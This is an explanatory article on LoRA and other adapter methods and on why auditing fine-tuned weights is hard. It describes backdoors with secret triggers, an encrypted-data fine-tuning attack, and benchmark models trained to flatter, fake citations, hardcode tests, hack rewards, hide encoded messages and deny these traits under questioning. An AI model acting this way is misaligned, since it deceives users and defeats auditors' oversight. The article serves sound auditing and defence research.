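# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and the difficulty of auditing weight changes

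## Fine-tuning, adapters and what an audit has to find out

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on text. Anyone with a copy of the model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into one that answers medical questions or writes in a company's house style. It can also give the model habits that its next user does not want and has no reason to expect. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of cheaper methods that train only a small set of new or selected numbers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The result is an adapter, usually a small file, that other people load on top of the original model, known as the base model.

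An audit of a fine-tuned model tries to establish what the fine-tuning did. This is a practical problem because so many fine-tuned models are shared. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the model-sharing website Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Publishers often release the weights without the full training data, so a person who downloads such a model has only the weights and whatever description the uploader wrote. The weights determine what the model computes for any input, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that changes to weights are not generally interpretable.

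### Weights, activations and the weight difference

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Most of the computation in both parts is multiplying vectors by matrices. After the last layer, the model uses one more multiplication to turn the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

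The matrices are the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types, and the vectors are the activations, which change with every input. The model produces one activation vector for each layer and token as it runs. An auditor can open a weight file without running the model, but activations exist only when the model processes text, so what an auditor learns from them depends on that text. If a hidden behaviour needs a rare input to set it off, activations from ordinary text may show no sign of it. This is the main reason Zhong and Raghunathan give for studying weights.

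Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program shows the model an example, computes how probable the model finds the desired response, and shifts the trainable weights slightly to raise that probability. In full fine-tuning every weight is trainable, so the result is a second model as large as the original. This was the complaint that led to PEFT. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has 175 billion parameters and takes up about 350 gigabytes. Each task it is fine-tuned on produces another model that takes up the same space. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, added a complaint closer to an auditor's, that having a separate large model for each task makes it hard to reason about what the training changed.

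The natural object to look at is the weight difference, written ΔW: the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix, entry by entry, for each matrix in the model. If *a* is the activation going into a matrix, then

W(fine-tuned)·a − W(base)·a = ΔW·a

so ΔW contains everything that fine-tuning did to that one multiplication. For the whole model the accounting is harder. The changed output of layer 1 becomes the input of layer 2, which has a ΔW of its own, and by layer 40 both the matrix and the vector arriving at it differ from those in the base model. A complete list of weight differences is therefore a complete record of the change and still some way from an account of its effects.

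### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the PEFT method behind most of the research on auditing adapters. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would let all d × k entries of ΔW vary. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful changes need far less freedom and have low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Any matrix of rank r or less can be written as a product BA, with B tall and thin (d rows, r columns) and A short and wide (r rows, k columns). LoRA therefore leaves W fixed and trains only B and A. The matrix that the model then uses is

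W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that the trainer picks. For an input x the output is Wx + (α/r)BAx. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base.

Suppose W is 4096 by 4096, a common size, and r is 16. Full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers in this matrix. LoRA trains 16 × 4096 in A and 4096 × 16 in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. In general, LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers and full fine-tuning trains d × k, so for a fixed r, LoRA's share shrinks as the matrix grows. The small r also limits what the adapter can do. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B computes everything the fine-tuning adds at this point in the model from those 16.

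The scaling factor α/r matters to an auditor because it is not part of the matrices B and A. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and kept it fixed, but other trainers choose different values. Someone who rebuilds ΔW from B and A with the wrong α gets the right directions at the wrong strength. An adapter contains one such pair of matrices for each weight matrix that the trainer chose to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, whereas Goel and colleagues adapted every linear layer except the embeddings.

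After training, the owner can keep the adapter separate or merge it, which means computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the sum in place of W. A merged model runs as fast as the base because it has the same shape and no extra steps. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it to recover W. Keeping adapters separate saves a lot of storage. With r = 4 and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned versions needed about 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes that full copies would have needed. On some tasks a rank of one or two was enough, although the full rank of these matrices can reach 12,288.

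### Other parameter-efficient methods

Other PEFT methods came before and after LoRA, and an auditor may encounter any of the following. They differ a good deal in what they leave behind to inspect, as discussed in the section on the choice of fine-tuning method.

The word "adapter" comes from bottleneck adapters, though people now use it for the trained parameters of any PEFT method. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small modules into each transformer layer. Each module projects an activation from d numbers down to a smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to d and adds the result to the original activation. Its parameters start near zero, so at first it changes the activation very little. Each module adds 2md + d + m parameters, and unlike a LoRA update, it can't be folded into the existing matrices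 because of the nonlinear function.

Prefix tuning leaves all the weights unchanged and changes what the model attends to. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed a short run of trained vectors before the input at every layer. Later tokens can attend to these "virtual tokens" as if they were words, though they correspond to no real ones. The trained vectors amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

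Prompt tuning is a simpler method that puts trained vectors only at the input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) needed only 20,480 trained numbers for a five-token prompt to a model of 11 billion parameters. When they looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the learned vectors, they found little that a person could interpret, apart from class labels they had used as starting values.

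Bias-only tuning trains the constants, called biases, that many layers add after a matrix multiplication. In BERT, an early Google language model, biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained only the biases and the final classifier. On small and medium datasets, this performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning and sometimes better.

IA3 uses multiplication, whereas the other methods use addition. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) trained vectors that rescale the attention keys, the attention values and the inner feed-forward activations in each layer. All entries start at one, so the vectors initially leave the model unchanged. Since scaling a matrix's output is the same as scaling its rows, the owner can fold the vectors permanently into the weights.

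*DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends LoRA by splitting each weight matrix into a magnitude (one number per column) and a direction. It trains the magnitudes directly and adjusts the direction with a LoRA pair, the thin matrices B and A. The adapted matrix is W + BA with every column rescaled to length one and then multiplied by its learned magnitude. *ChainDoRA* (2026) keeps this split but generates B and A from an even smaller set of numbers.

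### Singular directions and stable rank

A ΔW of 16 million entries is too large to read, even when 131,072 numbers suffice to produce it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to break it into parts. It rewrites any matrix as a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each v is an input direction, each u an output direction, and each σ, a singular value, the strength of the link between them. All the directions have length one, the v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The terms run from strongest to weakest. A single term does one simple thing: it measures how much of v the incoming activation contains, multiplies by σ, and adds that much of u to the output.

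A two-by-two example shows all of this. Let ΔW have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). It maps an input (x, y) to (3x, 4x), so y has no effect and every output lies on the line through the origin and (3, 4). The input direction is (1, 0), and the output direction is (3, 4) scaled to length one, or (0.6, 0.8). The only nonzero singular value is 5, the length of (3, 4). This ΔW has rank 1, so a LoRA adapter with r = 1 could represent it exactly, with the column (3, 4) as B, the row (1, 0) as A, and α/r equal to one.

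Rank counts directions without regard to their strength, and this makes it a crude measure. Change the matrix to rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6), and a second singular value appears, equal to 1. The rank is now 2, although one direction is still five times as strong as the other. Stable rank corrects for that. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one:

- a single singular value of 5 gives 25/25 = 1;
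- singular values 5 and 1 give 26/25 = 1.04;
- singular values 5 and 5 give 50/25 = 2.

A LoRA adapter with r = 16 has a rank of at most 16 in each matrix, but its stable rank can lie anywhere between 1 and 16. If the stable rank is near 1, an auditor has one main direction to explain, but if it is near 16, the singular values are nearly equal and there is no obvious direction to start with. When singular values are exactly equal, the decomposition is also not unique. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −4) and (4, 3) has singular values 5 and 5. It stretches every input by a factor of 5, so any pair of perpendicular input directions works equally well in the decomposition, and the pair that an SVD program prints is arbitrary.

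A large singular value indicates a strong change to a matrix, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the strongest change is the one an auditor cares about. Whether it usually is in practice is an empirical question, discussed in the section on tracing a weight difference.

### What the audit asks

Fine-tuning can introduce unwanted behaviour accidentally or deliberately. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task), the removal of refusals, and backdoors planted by an attacker. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model wants to know whether it contains anything hidden, what behaviour changed, which inputs trigger the change, and who can vouch for the file.

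The clearest example of hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan describe the typical form, in which an attacker trains the model on examples containing a secret string. Afterwards, the model complies with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains that string. Without the string, it refuses them, so ordinary safety tests find nothing wrong.

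Goel and colleagues built a milder version for research. One of their models mentions American professional basketball in its answers when the user's message opens with a "SEP code" (a made-up identification number) beginning with 432. Asked whether language models are smart, for example, it compares them to star players on a team. If the code starts differently or is missing, the model answers normally. An auditor who knew the form of the trigger could try all thousand three-digit openings in an afternoon, but a real auditor would not know the form. Goel and colleagues also tested a trigger made of a single zero-width space, an invisible character.

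Many of the changes an auditor would like to find don't depend on a secret string. A fine-tuned model might flatter every user, or slant its answers about one country's foreign policy. Anyone could notice such a change if they had the right conversation with the model and knew how the base model would have replied. Goel and colleagues define the wider task as answering a plain-language question about the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version, given both models. This is demanding because the question can be about any difference, and a tool that answers one kind of question may be useless for another. For instance, a clean backdoor scan doesn't show whether the model flatters users.

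Training data can help an audit when it is available, but it is often too large to read or not public. It can also mislead. Shenoy and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads harmless data and then encrypted data, which would look like gibberish to a reviewer. The resulting model answers harmful requests as long as both the request and the answer are encrypted.

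The page that accompanies a download may name the base model, the training data and the trainer, but the uploader wrote that page. Verifying its claims is more like checking a signature than studying the model's behaviour. Neither check replaces the other, because a file with a verified origin can still produce bad behaviour that its makers never noticed.

### What the auditor has to work with

How much of this an auditor can find out depends on access, and three situations cover most cases.

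An auditor with both the adapter and the base model is in the best position. For LoRA, the auditor can compute ΔW with one multiplication per matrix. The auditor can also run the model with and without the adapter on the same prompt and compare the replies, or weaken the adapter or remove parts of it and see how the model's behavior changes.

An auditor who has only the merged model can still read every weight and record activations, but the fine-tuning change is no longer stored separately from the base weights. If the base model is public and the auditor knows which one it is, subtracting its weights recovers ΔW, which for a LoRA merge has at most r singular values that stand out from rounding error. If the base is unknown, the auditor can't do this subtraction. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights instead. This detected backdoor inputs perfectly for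 some models but performed close to chance for others, so it is unreliable when the auditor can't tell beforehand which kind of model they have.

Query access means sending text to a model and reading its replies, as a customer of a commercial service does. Researchers call this black-box access, and call access to weights or activations white-box. Black-box tools differ in how much control they need. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets its automated auditor set the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and hold conversations of several turns, which is roughly what most services offer. Some of its stronger black-box tools need more control. One forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen, another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and a third feeds it raw text with no chat format.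 A service may well refuse some of these, so an outsider cannot always use a tool labelled "black-box".

### Testing tools on models with known behaviours

When an auditing tool reports that "this adapter makes the model favour its maker's products", the report may be correct or made up, and an ordinary downloaded model comes with no known answer to check it against. Researchers therefore train a chosen behaviour into a model and test whether the tool finds it. Goel and colleagues recommend this procedure because building a pair of models with a known difference is much easier than discovering an unknown difference. They trained 4,760 small adapters of rank 1, each with its own hidden topic and trigger, and kept 100 for testing. Most of the evidence on whether auditing works now comes from such test models.

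AuditBench is a public collection of test models that lets researchers compare tools on the same targets. Its main set is 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. All are trained to play PRISM-4, a fictitious company's assistant, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the model does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Pays the user plausible compliments | Always |
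| Emotional bond | Steers the talk towards attachment to itself | Most conversations |
| Self-promotion | Slants information in its own favour | Summaries and the like |
| Increasing pep | Grows far more enthusiastic | As a conversation gets longer |
| Defer to users | Agrees with false statements | When the user is wrong |
| Defend objects | Stands up for the dignity of lifeless things | When objects come up |
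| Animal welfare | Holds back information | When a user might hurt animals |
| Anti-regulation | Casts doubt on rules for AI | When specific laws come up |
| Secret loyalty | Leans towards Russia's interests | Policy discussions |
| Invented citations | Makes up references | Requests for sources on AI safety |
| Hardcoded tests | Writes code that only passes the given tests | Impossible programming problems |
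| Reward wireheading | Leaves loopholes that let a system collect reward without doing the task | When writing reward functions |
| Data poisoning | Hides encoded messages about AI welfare | When it takes its output for training data |
| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback | To researchers from the AI company Anthropic |

The question "under which inputs?" starts to matter in the lower half of the table. An auditor will probably notice the flattering model's behavior after chatting with it for ten minutes, but could talk to the optimistic model for a week and find nothing odd if they never mentioned working at Anthropic.

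Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, both using LoRA adapters of rank 64. In the first, transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. In the second, it trains on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the behaviour, written as reports of evaluations in which fictional researchers observed it in PRISM-4. The distinction matters for auditing because training on descriptions of its own behaviour gives the model more information that questioning could reveal.

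At this stage, many of the models readily confessed to their behaviour when asked directly. That would make the benchmark far too easy, so a further round of training taught them not to confess. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions with direct questions, role-play and tricks, and another language model rewrote the confessing replies so that they revealed nothing. This training also has two variants. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the rewritten replies alone. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, so it also trains the model directly against confessing. Both variants mix in demonstrations of the behaviour to keep it from fading while the model learns to conceal it. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 models.

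The developers did this concealment training in a new LoRA adapter, keeping the behaviour adapter fixed, and then added the two adapters together. An auditor of the weights therefore sees only the sum, with nothing to show which part produces the behaviour and which part makes the model deny it.

In tests of 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its trained behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Confessions became much rarer, and KTO reduced them more than SFT did. Models trained on documents still confessed more often than those trained on transcripts. The developers also released a parallel set of models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

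AuditBench scores a tool by giving it to an investigator, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions the target and then writes down ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model marks the attempt a success if any of the ten is right. Each combination of tool and target gets 16 attempts. Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates reported in later sections generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which of them is true. Because every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, AuditBench by itself also cannot measure the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models that a tool wrongly flags. For anyone screening thousands of mostly harmless adapters, that rate may matter more than the success rate.

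Several of the benchmark's 13 tool configurations read or alter activations, but none subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. Researchers studying weight differences have used the benchmark's models and added that step themselves. Their studies also share a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, which is that each behaviour came from a narrow, deliberate round of fine-tuning. This may leave cleaner traces than a fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

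## Why the numbers in an adapter do not show what it does

A LoRA file contains two tables of numbers, B and A, for each matrix it changes. Researchers give several reasons why a person can't tell from these numbers what the adapted model will do. A little algebra or a copy of the base model removes some of these obstacles, but others would remain even with much better tools.

### An adapter depends on its base model

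An adapter is a set of corrections to another model's matrices, so its numbers refer to that model's internal directions. In the rank-1 adapter from the previous section, B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 0). This A picks out the first number in the incoming activation, and what that number represents depends entirely on the base model.

Suppose the activation holds the inner values of a feed-forward layer, and someone swaps the first two values by swapping the first two rows of the matrix that produces them and the first two columns of the matrix that uses them. The base model gives exactly the same answers as before, because the same weights still multiply the same values. But the unchanged adapter now responds to the wrong value. One adapter file can therefore have different effects on two base models that behave identically.

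In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn. After each stage, they attached an adapter fitted to the original model and ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original, but the updated model always did better with it than without it, so an adapter keeps some of its benefit after a moderate change to its base model. An adapter can't be moved directly between model families, but *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a way to translate one without training data, using SVD to align the main directions of the two base models.

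An auditor can therefore mostly overcome this obstacle by getting the right base model. The auditor can then turn some of the adapter's directions into words by applying the model's last multiplication, which scores every possible next token, to the adapter's output directions. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried this on adapters made from "skill documents", which are written instructions for a class of tasks. Of the 40 highest-scoring words for an adapter, 40% appeared in the document behind it, compared with 8% in other documents. The words come without order or grammar, so they could show that an adapter has something to do with citations, but not whether the instruction was to add them or leave them out.

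### Different files can hold the same adapter

LoRA's weight difference is the product BA times a scaling factor, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

When r is 1, G is a single number. Setting G = 2 turns the pair B = (3, 4), A = (1, 0) into B = (6, 8), A = (0.5, 0), and setting G = −1 turns it into B = (−3, −4), A = (−1, 0). All three pairs multiply to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), so the model behaves the same with each. But a program that compared the original pair with the G = −1 pair number by number would rate them as exact opposites. At rank 16, G has 256 entries that can take almost any values, and each adapted matrix has its own G.

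A statement about single entries, such as "the third row of A is unusually large", is therefore a statement about the file and may say nothing about the model. Multiplying the factors out solves this, since ΔW is the same for every pair. It is wasteful, though, because the product has far more entries than the two factors. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the singular directions of ΔW without ever building it:

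1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B have length one and stand at right angles, and R_B is a small r × r matrix. This is called a QR decomposition. Do the same for A turned on its side, so that Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r × r.
3. Apply SVD to M. Its singular values are the singular values of ΔW.
4. Multiply the directions found for M by Q_B and Q_A, which gives the output and input directions of ΔW.

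For B = (3, 4) and A = (1, 0), Q_B is (0.6, 0.8), R_B is 5, Q_A is (1, 0) and R_A is 1, so M is 5. For B = (6, 8) and A = (0.5, 0), Q_B and Q_A are unchanged, R_B is 10 and R_A is 0.5, so M is again 5. Both files therefore give the same singular value and directions. With a fixed rule for choosing signs, the result is also the same for G = −1. Some ambiguity remains when two singular values are equal, for the reason given in the previous section. In a timing test, the shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds and direct SVD took 73 milliseconds.

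Han and colleagues then trained a network to predict facts about an adapter from this standard form. Each singular value and its two directions become one token. A first transformer combines the tokens of each matrix, and a second combines the results into a single vector describing the adapter. Han and colleagues compared this network with three general-purpose networks that read the raw B and A, and with GLNet, an earlier network whose layers are built to ignore the choice of G. The scores below are AUROC percentages, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

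| Predicted from the weights | Best network on raw B and A | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial features in an image adapter's training data | 60.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Bird traits in an image adapter's training data | 50.4 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Emotions in a text adapter's training data | 51.8 | 47.8 | 61.3 |

For the face adapters, nearly all of the gain comes from handling the ambiguity. GLNet and W2T handle it differently but perform equally well. When Han and colleagues removed the QR and SVD steps from W2T, its results fell almost to those of the raw-factor networks. The text adapters are more relevant to this kind of audit, but even W2T did little better than guessing on them.

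It did much better at predicting how well an adapter works. For adapters trained on school science questions with different training settings, it estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for the best raw-factor network. A version trained on adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 also did almost as well on adapters for version 1.5 as one trained on adapters for 1.5.

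Because B and A are not unique, a careless comparison of adapter files can mislead, but an auditor who knows this can easily avoid the mistake. Inferring a behaviour from the standard form is harder. W2T chooses among predefined labels and relies on a collection of adapters whose correct labels are known, which an auditor looking for an unlisted behaviour does not have.

### The size of a change does not track its effect

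An auditor who starts with the largest singular values of ΔW may miss the directions that change the output most. A singular value gives the strength of the link between an input direction and an output direction, but the effect also depends on how large the activations are along that input direction, which ΔW does not show. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6) has singular value 5 for the input direction (1, 0) and singular value 1 for (0, 1). If the activations that reach it look like (0.1, 10), the first direction adds a vector of length 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the output, and the second adds one of length 1 × 10 = 10.

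A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model without training it. It changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights (0.016%), and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A rank-16 LoRA for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix also has 131,072 trainable parameters. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) notes that agents' weight edits can work by removing an obstacle that hides an existing skill, such as a fault that wastes tokens, so an edit that improves mathematics scores need not contain the mathematics itself. Very small trained adapters can also have large effects, as the next section describes.

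Most of an adapter can be nearly irrelevant to what distinguishes it from other adapters. Swadha and colleagues compared the weight differences for 20 unrelated skills and found an average cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. After they subtracted the average adapter, only 11.6% of the energy (the sum of the squared entries) remained, and this remainder distinguished one skill from another. All these adapters came from the same generator network, which probably made them more alike than adapters trained by unrelated people would be. Even so, an auditor who explained the largest part of one of them would mostly have explained what it shared with the others.

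Subtracting the common part is also one remedy. After Swadha and colleagues did this, 73% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own document, up from 40%, and 11% appeared in others, up from 8%. This requires a pool of comparable adapters for the same base model, which an auditor with a single downloaded adapter may not have. Another remedy is to run the model and measure ΔW·a on real activations, but the inputs may never include a rare trigger.

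### Many layers act together

*Externalization in LLM Agents (2026)* describes the common objection that it is difficult to find out why a model behaved as it did because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of parameters rather than stored in separate modules that a person could inspect. An adapter has far fewer parameters, but each one acts through the whole model, which has nonlinear steps between its matrix multiplications.

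Suppose a unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. On some prompt, its input in the base model is −3. The adapter's changes to layers 5 and 9 would each raise that input by 2. With either change alone, the input is −1 and the unit still outputs zero. With both, the input is 1 and so is the output. An auditor who tested the layers one at a time would find that neither change has any effect. No single entry of either matrix contains the behaviour, because it depends on the sum of the changes and on the unit's original input.

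To predict a model's output from its weights, a reader has to carry out the model's computation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) tested whether a language model can learn to do this. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model received the weights of a tiny transformer and an input, and had to predict the transformer's output. Its accuracy stuck at 45%. When the researchers broke the computation into explicit steps, accuracy rose to 99% on transformers Qwen hadn't seen. Qwen had all the weights in both cases, and the difficulty lay in putting the steps together.

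Ahmed ran a less favourable test, with no special training and no tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text. It got local calculations right, and for one network it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. It was much worse at identifying what the networks were for. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and it named CIFAR-10, a famous set of vehicle and animal pictures, for all three networks trained on fast food.

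In one control, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a real CIFAR-10 network so that the four vehicle classes sat at unusual positions. Claude still found that those four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the standard order, so all four names were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these results come from single runs on one model, and Ahmed doesn't claim that they refute Takehi and colleagues. They do show that a fluent and partly correct account of some weights can come from what the reader already knew about popular datasets.

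Swadha and colleagues measured the same gap for adapters. They trained a network to turn an adapter's weights into a prompt for a writer model, which then tried to reproduce the skill document. The weights contributed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of text, while identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits. But a different network, trained to match adapters with documents, picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The weights therefore contained the skill's identity, but the prompt-writing network failed to turn it into text. A writer model that ran the adapter inside its base model got more than ten times as much information from the adapter as any method that only read the weights.

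The argument applies only to single entries, and several experiments have tied behaviour to larger pieces of an adapter. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters for ALFWorld, a household game played in text, and gave one of them an arbitrary habit of typing "inventory" just before the winning move. Rule success was 92% when they kept only the adapter's changes to the feed-forward matrices, 7% with only the attention changes, and zero with only the first nine layers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that projecting weight differences onto their dominant singular direction isolates implanted behaviours. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them, with the best results yet on AuditBench. Later sections examine such methods in detail.

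### A trigger may be harder to find than the behaviour

An auditor who knows that a model contains a hidden behaviour may still be unable to find the input that triggers it. Goel and colleagues, whose tool could name hidden topics but not the codes that triggered them, compare this to a short function that computes the SHA-256 hash of any text and returns "yes" if the hash matches a fixed value and "no" otherwise. A hash function turns text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. Anyone who reads the function can see that it can return "yes" or "no", but finding an input that makes it return "yes" is practically impossible.

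In the analogy, the possible outputs correspond to the behaviour and the matching input to the trigger. A model only has to produce some version of a behaviour to describe it. But to describe the trigger, it would have to run its own trigger detector in reverse, which can be hard even when running it forwards is easy.

Goel and colleagues say this explanation is partly speculative and that triggers may not be harder to find. Their own test gives a reason for caution, because it used three-digit codes, so the strength of a hash cannot explain why the tool failed. Hash functions are also designed so that a nearly correct guess gives no hint of the answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning is not. If a nearly correct trigger partly sets off the behaviour, an auditor can search for the full trigger by keeping the changes that strengthen the behaviour. Goel and colleagues mention that search methods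 have had promising results in trigger-recovery competitions, and suggest combining them with methods that name the behaviour.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a skilled attacker could plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. No efficient scanner can therefore certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. The result doesn't imply that the backdoors in shared adapters are this hard to detect, and scanners may catch many cruder ones.

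### Comparison with prompts and source code

A company that wants a model to follow its house style can fine-tune an adapter or write a prompt, such as a page of instructions placed before every conversation. It can read the prompt before using it, correct a single line, or give it to a model from another maker. Swadha and colleagues list these advantages as their reason for trying to turn adapters back into documents.

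A person can understand a prompt without knowing what a model will do with it. In the ALFWorld experiments, two of the adapters each had an arbitrary rule built in, and the adapted models followed their rules in 87% and 85% of games. When Swadha and colleagues gave the unadapted 7-billion-parameter model the same rules in plain words, it followed them in only 3% and 19% of games. Anyone who read the prompt and expected the model to follow it would have been wrong in most games. A stronger model would presumably follow the rules more often.

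The effects of longer texts were no easier to predict. Adding 148 words of advice to an ordinary ALFWorld adapter raised its success rate from 81.3% to 85.8%, while adding an 847-word document lowered it to 71.6%. Swadha and colleagues think the long text moved the adapted model too far from its training conditions, which included no such text.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares changes to weights with changes to saved instructions, and makes the same distinction between inspecting a text and predicting its effect. In one commercial system, an automatic revision of a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge model favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. A reviewer could have read the whole revision and taken it for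 an improvement in style.

Soft prompts, the trained vectors used in prompt tuning, are as hard to read as weights, despite their text-like format. As the previous section mentioned, the vocabulary entries nearest to these vectors usually make little sense. In an early experiment, the researchers who made the SEP-code models trained a soft prompt to make the original model imitate a fine-tuned one. The two models behaved very similarly, but when the researchers tried to interpret the vectors, they found no resemblance to the trained behaviour or its trigger. A text-like format therefore does not help an auditor if training can fill it with arbitrary numbers.

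Weights determine what a computer does, as source code does, but they lack the named parts and the fixed meaning for each line that let programmers read each other's code. *Don't Train It, Write It* describes recent attempts to have AI models read and write another network's weights "much like code", and calls the results so far mixed.

The source code of a neural network doesn't help much either, because it describes the architecture but not the learned behaviour. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) makes this point about networks that estimate power flows in electricity grids. With the code and the training recipe, an auditor can test the architecture with random starting weights, but testing what the network learned requires the trained weights and the exact details of how its inputs were prepared. Even readable code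 has limits. Nobody can find the trigger in the function from Goel and colleagues' analogy, although it is only a few lines of ordinary Python that anyone can follow.

### Should developers put changes in text instead?

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll argue that developers should store what a system learns in text wherever they can, an approach they call "legible learning". To study reward hacking, they built three settings with a deliberately flawed reward. They then compared reinforcement learning, which improves the score by changing the weights, with GEPA, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and keeps versions that score well.

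In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of trusting users and correcting sceptical ones. GEPA produced a prompt with an explicit instruction to check the user's history for signs of trust and choose the answer accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning also treated the two groups differently, but this very rarely appeared in their written reasoning. Deleting the instruction from GEPA's prompt reduced the reward hacking and generally kept the useful advice.

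Biddulph and Carroll report several drawbacks to this approach. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Sometimes the deletion left harmless-looking phrases that still caused some of the hacking. And if the model already had a bad habit before the process began, the prompt didn't need to mention it. In an early version of a word game, for example, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers but often didn't, so GEPA added nothing about this to the prompt. Because a readable prompt records only what the optimiser added, an auditor still has to examine the underlying model.

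Another argument for text is that changes to it can be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, contrasts memory in weights, which it calls "opaque to audit", with memory in external files, which people can inspect and in principle undo. An edit to the weights leaves no record of the fact it replaced. *VeriPhy* (2026) describes a system designed on this principle, which improves without changing its weights so that human reviewers can read each edit.

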